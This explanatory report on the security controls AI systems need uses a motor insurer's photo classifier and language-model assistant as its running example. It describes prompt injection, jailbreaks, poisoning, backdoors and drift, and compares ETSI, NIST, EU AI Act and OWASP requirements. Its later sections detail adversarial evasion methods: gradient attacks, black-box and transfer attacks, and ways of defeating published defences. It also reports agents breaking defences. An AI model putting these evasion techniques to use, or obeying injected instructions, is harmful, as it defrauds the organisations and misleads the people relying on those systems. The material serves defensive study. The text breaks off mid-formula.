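# AI-specific risks a security baseline must address: adversarial attacks, model drift, API vulnerabilities and data leakage

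## What a security baseline is, and why AI systems need more than the usual one

A security baseline is the minimum set of security requirements that every system of a given kind should meet, whatever further protection it needs. Organisations meet those requirements with controls, technical or organisational measures that reduce a risk: a firewall is a control, and so is a rule that two people must approve a large payment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for the federal government, and NIST's *baseline* entry in its glossary gives the term much the same sense, a predefined set of controls for organisations with common needs, which each of them then tailors. (Engineers also use "baseline" for a snapshot of a system's hardware, software and documentation at a given moment. Such a snapshot records how a system stands and sets no requirement.)

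How much the minimum contains depends on the stakes. For federal systems, NIST publishes security baselines for low, moderate and high impact, plus a privacy baseline that applies at every level. A minimum is needed because organisations often neglect the basics. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) found that missing multifactor authentication, weak password management and missing backups repeatedly exposed critical infrastructure to intrusions, and that small and medium-sized organisations were falling behind.

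### What the usual baseline covers

A baseline for an ordinary business application usually covers six things. Access control limits who can see or change data. Patching replaces software that has known flaws. Input validation rejects data in the wrong form before the program acts on it, so a date field accepts only dates. Encryption makes stored or transmitted data unreadable without a key, logging records what happened, and backup lets the organisation restore what it has lost.

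Published lists of baseline controls differ slightly. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme has five controls, and East Midlands Growth Hub's *5 cyber essentials every business needs in 2026* lists them as firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and patch management. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* adds governance, meaning who in the organisation is accountable for the risk.

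A motor insurer, for example, might have two AI systems. One is a photo classifier, a model that sorts pictures of damaged cars and flags claims that look fraudulent. The other is an assistant built on a large language model, which reads claimants' emails and looks up their policies. Partner garages reach both through an API, the interface through which other software sends inputs to a model and receives its outputs. Even with all six of the usual protections in place, a claimant can attack either system without a stolen password or an unpatched server, by retouching a photo until the classifier passes it or hiding a sentence in an email that changes what the assistant does.

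### The parts of an AI system

The model is only one part of an AI system, which also includes the data, prompts, software, tools and interfaces around it. The table covers the insurer's two systems part by part.

| Part | At the insurer | Risks that enter there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past claim photos, labelled honest or fraudulent | Data poisoning: someone inserts malicious examples to change what the model learns |
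| Weights (the numbers that training has adjusted) | The classifier's own file; a language model from a supplier | A backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present; theft of the file; traces of training records |
| Prompts | The insurer's standing instructions to the assistant; users' questions | Jailbreaks, prompts by which a user tries to make the model break its own rules; disclosure of the instructions |
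| Retrieved documents | Claimants' emails, policy records | Prompt injection: a third party places instructions in material that the model reads; disclosure of other customers' data |
| Tools | The policy look-up | A manipulated model uses its access on an attacker's behalf |
| Serving software | Web server, code libraries, logs | Ordinary software flaws; logs full of claimants' details |
| API | The garages' connection, which carries photos and questions in and answers out | Evasion, the alteration of an input so that a classifier gets it wrong; model extraction, the reconstruction of a model from its answers; overload; drift in the incoming photos |

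Some of these entrances have to stay open. Access control works largely by keeping strangers out, but the insurer cannot stay in business unless its claims department accepts photos and letters from strangers.

No single organisation controls every row, either. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application for generative AI (systems that produce text or images). The insurer can inspect its own claim photos, but it has to rely on its supplier for information about what went into the language model.

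### What attackers want and what they know

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's aim, and the first three aims are long familiar in computer security. An attack on availability stops other users from getting timely service, for instance by sending the insurer's assistant inputs that take an unusual amount of computation. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as a clean result for a faked dent. An attack on confidentiality extracts restricted information, such as a claimant's medical details, the assistant's instructions or the classifier itself. Vassilev and colleagues label these attacks "privacy", though they target secrets about the model as well as about people. The fourth aim, added for generative AI, is misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce, as when a garage employee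 talks the assistant into writing phishing emails.

Attackers can use the same technique for several aims. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection through third-party material under availability, integrity and privacy, and their diagram of attacks on generative AI also includes it under misuse. An insurer that tests only whether a doctored email can get a claim approved won't know whether the same email could extract another customer's policy.

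The taxonomy also classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and may only be able to send inputs and see answers. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the weights. Few real fraudsters have white-box knowledge, but testers assume attackers have it because this shows how a system performs in the worst case. The assumption also covers adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence and revises after each failure.

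An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. A claimant knows nothing about the insurer's models but writes the email that the assistant will read. A garage knows no more, but it can send thousands of photos through the API and study the answers. If the insurer built its assistant on openly published weights, anyone could download the same model and test attacks on it in private. A baseline that depends on attackers staying ignorant is weak because the insurer does not control what they find out.

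On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and adds an index of these attacks. An agent is an AI system in which a language model takes actions by calling tools. The insurer's assistant is a simple example because it can call a policy look-up. The draft uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) where the 2025 edition used AI, but it still classifies attacks by the attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge.

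### Why the usual controls fall short

An AI system still needs all the ordinary protections, because it runs on ordinary servers and fails in the same ways as other software. Specialists disagree about how much of the danger those protections already cover. The risks they miss come mostly from the way a model gets its behaviour.

When a conventional program pays a claim it should have refused, an engineer can usually trace the error to a faulty condition, correct it and ship a patch. The photo classifier has no such condition to correct, because training produced its behaviour by adjusting many weights together, and no single weight holds the rule for recognising a faked dent. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, notes that models learn their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Repair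 is also less exact, because retraining the classifier on examples of the error may change its answers on other photos, including ones it used to get right. The whole model therefore needs testing again.

Another remedy is to surround a model with guardrails, rules and filters that block forbidden requests or outputs. Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's first author, proved in a May 2026 paper that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that there are limits to what a finite system of rules can prove. NIST explained that attackers cannot use the proof to find a prompt that works, and that defenders can still make the search very expensive. But because patching a language model once is not enough, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the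 guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. A baseline for AI systems must therefore require continuing work as well as a configuration.

Input validation is also harder for language models than for databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this because the programmer fixes the command in advance and the database treats whatever the user enters only as data. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. The insurer's instructions and the claimant's email reach the model as one stretch of text, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. An attacker can therefore put instructions in the email that the model may follow, an attack called prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications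 to instructions and data sharing one channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. Filtering out suspicious phrases helps little, since an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly and an email that contains one is still in a valid format. The post advises limiting what the model can do if an attack succeeds, and not using a language model at all where the organisation cannot tolerate the residual risk (what remains after the controls are in place).

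Errors in AI systems are also statistical. A test of ordinary code can check that a function returns the right answer, whereas a test of a classifier measures how often it is wrong. If the insurer's classifier misses 2% of the fraudulent claims in a test set, that figure holds for similar claims from people who are not looking for ones it will miss. A fraudster who can keep trying has a better chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 63% for a hundred attempts with a 1% chance each. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. An error rate is therefore of little use for judging security without knowing how many attempts the API allows and what an attacker can learn from each answer.

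### Drift, a failure without an attacker

An AI system can also get worse without anyone changing it. Data drift is a change in a deployed model's inputs. For example, garages buy new cameras and new car models appear, so the photos no longer resemble those the insurer used to train its classifier. Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for a given input. A sharp close-up of a dent may have been good evidence of an honest claim before image generators became common, but the same picture now deserves suspicion. In both cases the code and weights are unchanged since release, so a check for unauthorised changes would not detect the drift.

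Sources disagree on whether drift is a security matter. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define security as resilience against intentional attacks and place shifts in the data under safety, which concerns unintended harm. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude failures without an adversary from their taxonomy. NSA and its partners, however, treat drift as one of three main risks to data security in AI, along with poisoned data and the data supply chain. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) similarly counts harms from malfunction and unintended actions as incidents, along with attacks.

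A baseline should take the broader view and cover failures that no attacker caused. Conventional baselines already do this by requiring backups, which protect against disk failure as well as ransomware. The insurer's classifier is also a control against fraud, so as it becomes less accurate, more fraudulent claims get through even if nobody has attacked it.

Drift can also be hard to tell from an attack. NSA and its partners suggest that gradual change more likely means drift, while abrupt change more likely means an attempt to compromise the model. That is a reasonable first guess, but one of their own examples of drift, an upstream system switching from miles to kilometres, is abrupt. An attacker could also cause gradual change by feeding in poisoned examples a few at a time. The insurer has to watch for both with the same monitoring, and often will not know which it has found until someone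 investigates.

Lin and colleagues' distinction matters again once investigators find the cause, because the remedies differ. Retraining on recent claims is the natural remedy for drift. But if someone caused the change by planting false examples among those claims, retraining would train the model on those examples, as the attacker intended.

### Two meanings of "data leakage"

Security staff use "data leakage" to mean the disclosure of information to someone who should not have it, which is the sense relevant to a security baseline. For example, a model can reproduce a claimant's address from its training data, or an assistant can show one customer another customer's policy.

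Data scientists often use "data leakage" to mean that test data has slipped into training. If the insurer holds five photos of each damaged car and divides the photos at random between a training set and a test set, many cars will appear in both. The classifier can then score well by recognising cars from the training set, and its accuracy will fall on new claims. Dividing the data by claim prevents this by keeping all five photos in the same set. NSA and its partners advise keeping training, development and evaluation sets free of overlap. This kind of leakage leads the insurer to believe its fraud detection works better than it does, but it exposes no secrets, so encryption would not help.

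## What current AI baselines require

Organisations can base their AI security baseline on existing texts. The most complete finished one is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a European standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). NIST has two documents in draft, the EU's AI Act has an article on security, and OWASP, a community of software security specialists, ranks the risks. These texts differ most on drift and leakage, and only the AI Act is legally binding.

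### The European standard and the British code behind it

ETSI took its text from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025. The government said it aimed to turn the code into an ETSI standard, a plan that 80% of respondents to a public consultation had endorsed. ETSI issued a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the European standard on 8 December. The government has said it will update its code to match the standard.

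National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. A company has to follow the standard only where a law, regulator or contract requires it, and the British code is also voluntary. In both documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company that claims to meet the standard has to satisfy each "shall" that applies to it but may depart from a "should".

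ETSI arranges 13 principles in five phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
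| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and others affected |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Keep up updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Under these principles stand 72 numbered provisions, and 49 of them contain at least one "shall". Most name the people responsible, in three main roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators build it into their own infrastructure and maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and look after its integrity. (ETSI also defines end-users and "affected entities", mainly as people whom the other three have to inform or protect.)

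One organisation can hold several roles. The motor insurer holds all three for its photo classifier if it trained the model on its own claims. For the assistant, the supplier developed the language model and the insurer operates the system. If the insurer built the application around that model, it also counts as a developer.

A developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve must tell the operator, who must tell end-users. Operators must also test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support. But ETSI only recommends that developers share their own test findings, so the insurer might test the assistant without knowing what weaknesses the supplier's testers had already found. The UK government notes that its code probably doesn't cover companies that sell models without developing or deploying them, so these sellers may have no duties under it.

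### Requirements and recommendations

The table lists the ETSI provisions that bear most directly on the risks AI adds.

| Risk | Provision | Who | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs (inputs built to make a model err or misbehave) | 5.1.2-2: design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure | Developers, operators | Shall |
| Misuse of tools after a prompt injection | 5.1.2-6: grant the system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess the risk | Developers, operators | Shall |
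| Data poisoning | 5.2.4-2: document where public training data came from, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it | Developers | Shall |
| Data poisoning | 5.2.4-2.1: include the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection | Developers | Should |
| Tampering with a model file | 5.2.4-1.2: release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that expose any change to a file | Developers | Shall |
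| Flaws in someone else's model | 5.2.3-3: re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Developers, operators | Shall |
| Attacks through an API | 5.2.2-2: apply controls, such as rate limits, to any API offered to outsiders | Developers | Shall |
| Theft of stored data | 5.2.1-4: protect sensitive data against unauthorised access | All roles, including end-users | Shall |
| Leakage through outputs | 5.2.5-4: check that outputs do not let users reconstruct the training data or non-public parts of the model | Developers | Should |
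| Drift or late signs of poisoning | 5.4.2-2: analyse logs for unwanted outputs and unexpected behaviour | Operators | Should |
| Drift | 5.4.2-4: monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security | Developers, operators | Should |

ETSI recommends drift monitoring but never requires it. The only "shall" in Principle 12, on monitoring, obliges operators to log what the system and its users do. ETSI only recommends that they check those logs for signs of drift. The insurer could therefore meet every requirement while its classifier missed more fraud each month because garages had bought new cameras. Provision 5.1.2-2 mentions unexpected inputs, but it covers design and development, and drift begins after release.

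ETSI treats leakage through outputs similarly. It requires everyone involved to protect training data against unauthorised access, but someone who extracts a claimant's address by questioning a model may be authorised to use the API. The required API controls can slow that person down. ETSI recommends, but does not require, checking whether outputs reveal training data and including membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data) among the threats an organisation considers.

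ETSI lists prompt injection in its introduction among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but no provision mentions it. The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks presumably covers it. The provision on permissions is more useful against prompt injection, and it matches David C's advice to limit the damage.

ETSI is also stricter about new models than updated ones. The insurer has to re-run evaluations on a language model it intends to use. If the supplier later makes a major change to the model, ETSI recommends, but does not require, that the supplier test it as a new model.

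### No numerical threshold

ETSI does not define how well a system must "withstand" an attack, and no provision in the standard sets a numerical threshold. If testers submitted 1,000 retouched photos of faked damage and the insurer's classifier accepted 50, an assessor could not tell from the standard whether it had withstood the attack. The same would be true if it accepted 500. ETSI has a separate specification on assessing conformity.

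The standard also allows for different levels of protection, since operators choose controls partly by cost and their own tolerance for risk. In provision 5.1.3-4, ETSI concedes that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls in place.

There is a reasonable case for leaving numbers out of the standard. A figure that suited a film recommender would be far too lax for a hospital scanner, and attack methods change faster than standards do. But without them, two insurers can both claim to meet EN 304 223 when one has a far weaker classifier, and a customer can't see the difference without asking for test results.

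### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST is splitting its AI security guidance between a document about priorities and a set of documents about controls. The priorities document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework is a voluntary list of outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile indicates which outcomes deserve priority in a particular setting.

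The Cyber AI Profile is broader than ETSI's standard. Besides securing AI systems, it covers using AI to defend networks and defending them against attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave "AI" undefined so that the profile can apply to anything from expert systems to agents. The profile is also less specific about how to achieve security, because it describes outcomes for an organisation to aim for and leaves detailed controls to the overlays.

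NIST's Cyber AI Profile is still at an early stage. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST reports that participants at a workshop that January requested consistent terms and asked how stable the profile would be over time. It held three more working sessions in April and May and had planned a fuller public draft for 2026. In November, the project's web page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

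The overlays start from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems of any kind. As NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains, an overlay customises those controls for a specific technology or setting. It can add controls or guidance, change a control's wording, or fill in a value that the catalogue leaves blank.

In January 2026 NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the first overlay, for predictive AI, a category that would include the insurer's photo classifier. One of its examples is control RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning. The catalogue lets each organisation decide how often to scan, but the overlay specifies scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets from its own risk assessment. It also gives guidance on what to scan, including machine-learning frameworks, specialised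 libraries and model files.

Under this overlay, the insurer would scan again after each significant retraining, even if the servers had not changed. The scan would check the software around the classifier for known flaws, but it would not measure how many retouched photos get past the classifier.

RA-05 is the most heavily adapted of the eleven controls in the outline. NIST adds guidance to all eleven without changing their basic wording, but RA-05 is the only one in which it also fills in a blank. The selection of controls is a bigger change, because NIST assumes that an organisation already meets its baseline for moderate-impact systems, and six of the eleven are not in that baseline.

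For control SI-03(08), NIST suggests parsing inputs for system commands, much as defenders look for SQL injection. That may suit a model that takes sensor readings, but it would not suit the insurer's assistant, because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST plans separate overlays for generative AI, agents and AI developers.

None of those has appeared in draft. NIST planned to publish drafts of the method and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year (April to June), and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, the January outline was still the latest overlay text on NIST's web page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The page has that title because a presidential order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". The outline will need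 revision because it matches each control to attacks in the 2025 taxonomy, which NIST is replacing.

The overlays will be guidance when they are finished. NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find relevant.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act will be binding only for high-risk systems. The Act identifies these through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, and Annex I, which lists laws on products that may contain AI. The insurer would first have to establish whether either of its systems is high-risk.

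The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the duties for high-risk AI systems. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, perform consistently throughout their life, and resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Technical measures must address, "where appropriate", data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. If a system keeps learning after release, its makers must also reduce the risk that its own biased outputs feed back into later training.

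These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for AI in the products under Annex I. It lists the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the new timetable. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

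The rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market or in service when they start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For example, a private company that deployed an Annex III system in November 2027 and never redesigned it would not have to comply with Article 15. Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### The OWASP lists

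OWASP's lists have no legal force and set no requirements. They rank risks and suggest remedies, and developers use them to decide what to deal with first. OWASP (2026) published its latest *Top 10 for LLM Applications* on 3 August, drawing on hundreds of experts and thousands of real incidents, and cross-referenced it to a separate top ten for agentic applications. (LLM stands for large language model.)

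The order, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, is:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. In OWASP's announcement of 1 September, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said expert judgement and incident records agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity backs the project and has a commercial interest in agent security, but ETSI's provision on permissions reflects the same concern.

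The list is of little use for the insurer's classifier. It covers applications built on language models, so it has no entry for evasion by a retouched photo, and it has none for model drift either.

### Where the texts agree and differ

The ETSI standard, the NIST drafts and the British code all supplement ordinary security. Megas and colleagues assume that a cybersecurity programme already exists, and the UK government describes its AI code as an addendum to its code for software. ETSI, NIST's outline, Article 15 and OWASP all mention data poisoning. All but Article 15 also deal with permissions. Article 15 doesn't mention them, which is a notable gap for agents because what an attacker can gain depends heavily on what the model is allowed to do.

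Article 15 is the strictest on drift because it requires a high-risk system to perform consistently for as long as it is in use. A provider that never checked for drift would have trouble showing that its system met this requirement. In its outline, NIST warns that small configuration changes can cause drift, under CM-04, the control on analysing the impact of changes. That control would not catch the drift caused by new cameras in the insurer example, because nobody at the insurer changed anything. A control on continuous monitoring might catch it, and NIST proposes to include one, but the outline has no guidance for it yet.

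NIST goes further than ETSI on leakage. Its outline selects SC-07(10), a control against exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data), and extends it to information about the model and its training data that escapes through normal use of the application. The guidance describes tests for this leakage and bases their frequency on how sensitive the data is. NIST also proposes a control on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a trained model. An organisation that holds medical details in its claims files has good reason to borrow from the outline, although it is unfinished, or at least to treat ETSI's recommended output checks as mandatory.

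Where baselines use numbers at all, the organisation chooses them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act obliges makers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Buyers can compare these figures, but accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to performance under attack. NIST's guidance on control SA-15(01) comes closer to setting a security threshold. An organisation sets its own quality metrics, which can include resilience to known types of attack, and is expected not to deploy a model that falls short of them.

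Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, so common measures may follow. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the article's provisions and offer their analysis as a contribution to that work. Until such benchmarks exist, the insurer has to decide how many retouched photos in a thousand are too many and write that figure into its baseline.

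## Altered inputs that fool classifiers and detectors

Random changes to a photo usually make little difference to a classifier's answer, but a claimant trying to fool an insurer's classifier can search for changes that reverse the answer while the picture looks almost the same to a person. Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett (2023), in *Adversarial AI in Insurance*, warned that slightly falsified pictures could lead a motor insurer to pay for much more damage than a car has.

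The insurer Aviva stopped record levels of claims fraud in 2025 as fraudsters made more use of AI-generated images and documents, according to *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused* (O'Hanlon, 2026). A fraudster can generate a fake and then, in a separate step, alter it to get past a classifier.

### Searching for the change

In training, a computer adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. If x is the photo, y its correct label, θ the weights and δ the change, the attacker's problem is to

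maximise L(x + δ, y, θ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The limit ε is the most that any one pixel may change. It is a proxy for the requirement that the picture still look right.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the insurer's classifier worked this way and flagged any photo with a score above zero as fraudulent. To lower the score as far as possible, a fraudster would subtract ε from every pixel with a positive weight and add ε to every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by ε times the size of that pixel's weight, so the score falls by ε × Σ|wᵢ| in total.

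A black-and-white photo of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.01, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. A photo of a faked dent that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4 and passes, though no pixel has changed by more than about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random changes of the same size affect the score far less because most of them cancel out. If every weight in the example has a size of 0.01 and each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth of the change from the deliberate attack. A classifier that classifies grainy photos accurately may therefore still be easy to evade.

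An attacker can calculate how steeply the loss rises or falls with each pixel even though real image classifiers are not linear. Together, these slopes form the gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and trims any change that exceeds ε.

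Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this, finding that networks were more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Vassilev and colleagues mention another explanation, that models rely on image features that do not match what people perceive. The linear sum is still a good guide to how small changes add up, but it does not fully explain why evasion works.

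Attackers have less freedom with other kinds of input. Malware has to keep running after the alterations, so its author cannot nudge every feature up or down at will. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks designed for images often produce unusable results in such settings, although researchers have built working evasions of Android malware detectors and of a commercial malware detector. Text is awkward in a similar way, because it has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. (Hidden instructions to a language model are a different attack, prompt injection.)

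### Attacks with and without the weights

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient directly, but one who can only send photos and read the answers has to estimate it. If the API returns a confidence score, the attacker can submit slightly different versions of a photo and see which changes lower the score. If it returns only "honest" or "fraudulent", the attacker can start from a photo that passes and change it step by step towards the intended picture, making sure it still passes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A garage with an API connection could send that many in a day unless the insurer limited its queries.

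Attackers can also prepare an altered photo without querying the insurer. They train or download a substitute model, find an alteration that fools it, and submit the photo once. This often succeeds because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes.

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) measured this transfer on detectors of AI-generated images. Their main metric, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real photo. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every pair wrongly scores 0. The team altered both real and generated images, changing each pixel by at most 16/255. With full access to each of seven detectors, they reduced every AUROC to 0.05 or less.

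They then attacked each detector with changes optimised against the other six together. AUROC still fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. Changes optimised against a single detector transferred less evenly. Those made for detectors built on CLIP, a widely used image model, sharply reduced the AUROC of other CLIP-based detectors but cut that of two detectors with a different design by no more than 5.5%. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the insurer uses therefore does better to attack several substitutes at once.

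The group attack also cut AUROC by 20% to 81% on five detectors that other researchers had trained independently. In a separate comparison at several sizes of change, random noise cut AUROC by 10% to 16% on average, while the attack cut it by 65% to 87%, which fits the cancelling-out in the linear example. Eddoubi and colleagues also used noise calculated on a different detector to change a commercial detector's verdict on a well-known fake from 70% confidence that it was fake to 91% confidence that it was real.

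These results are close to a worst case. Eddoubi and colleagues do not describe their changes as invisible, and at 16/255 they measured clear structural differences from the originals. Lossy compression can weaken a transferred attack, and they saved their images without it. An insurer that compresses every upload might make some of these attacks fail, but an attacker who knows about the compression can look for changes that survive it.

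### A test on real cars

Attacks on physical objects are harder because the attacker cannot control what happens between the object and the camera. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024 would still recognise stop signs and 25 mph signs with patterned stickers on them. Because the cars' software was secret, they reproduced three published attacks and optimised each against two publicly available AI models.

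Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign. The team drove each combination three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons. Two combinations succeeded, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and each worked on all three runs. The attack success rate across combinations was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

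One likely reason is the cars' memory for signs, which is separate from the image model. Three of the four cars stored a sign after it had been visible for one second, and still had it stored a minute after the researchers hid it. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If they had a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, they would have only a 35% chance of working at all ten. A fake sign needs to fool the car only once, so a 10% chance at each of ten independent moments gives it a 65% chance overall.

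The insurer could copy this design by asking for ten photos from different angles and investigating if the classifier flags any of them. But if the classifier wrongly and independently flagged 2% of honest photos, the insurer would investigate about 18% of honest claimants. Ten photos also would not give the insurer ten independent chances to catch a fraudster, who could alter them all with one method. The low success rate of attacks on the road is weak evidence that attacks on an upload portal would rarely succeed, because the claimant controls every pixel of the file and needs no sticker.

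### Defences that later failed

Most defences take one of three approaches described in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Developers can train the classifier on altered inputs, add a second model that detects and rejects them, or clean each input before classifying it. Researchers have reported strong results for many such defences, but later work has shown that more than thirty of the peer-reviewed ones are ineffective.

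Carlini and Wagner got past ten early methods for detecting altered images, and later research found that detecting them reliably is about as hard as classifying them correctly. A detector can be fooled because it is also a trained classifier, and an attacker can search for a change that fools both the detector and the original model.

Other defences made the gradient useless to attackers. For example, a system might round each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the photo. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so the calculated gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to change the pixel. The classifier itself is as fragile as before. Attackers got round this by keeping the rounding when they ran the model and replacing it with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. Vassilev and colleagues report that this technique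 defeated several published defences. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more with attacks designed for each one, and argued that developers should test new defences this way instead of relying on well-known attacks.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defences mainly by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limit. The standard test combines four attacks, and the leaderboard lowers a model's figure if someone finds a better attack. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The newest models on the list date from 2024.

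| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (published 2020) | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (published 2020) | 79.28% | 7.40% |
| *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (published 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
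| Highest-ranked model (published 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best model on the list still fails on more than a quarter of the images, which are easier than those a claims department handles. On a harder version with a hundred classes, the best score on RobustBench is 42.66%.

MeanSparse, a 2024 defence, scored 75.28% robust accuracy on the standard test, which would put it first, but an attack using the same gradient approximation reduced that to 73.10%. A robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it without any change to the model.

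Finding better attacks also depends less and less on specialists. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues gave language-model agents the papers and code for 51 real defence implementations, and the best agent broke 21% of them. Language models have become much better at programming since then.

### Adversarial training and its price

The defence behind the leaderboard's highest scores is adversarial training. At each step, the developer attacks the current model to find damaging alterations of the training images, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. The next step attacks the updated model. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss an attacker can cause:

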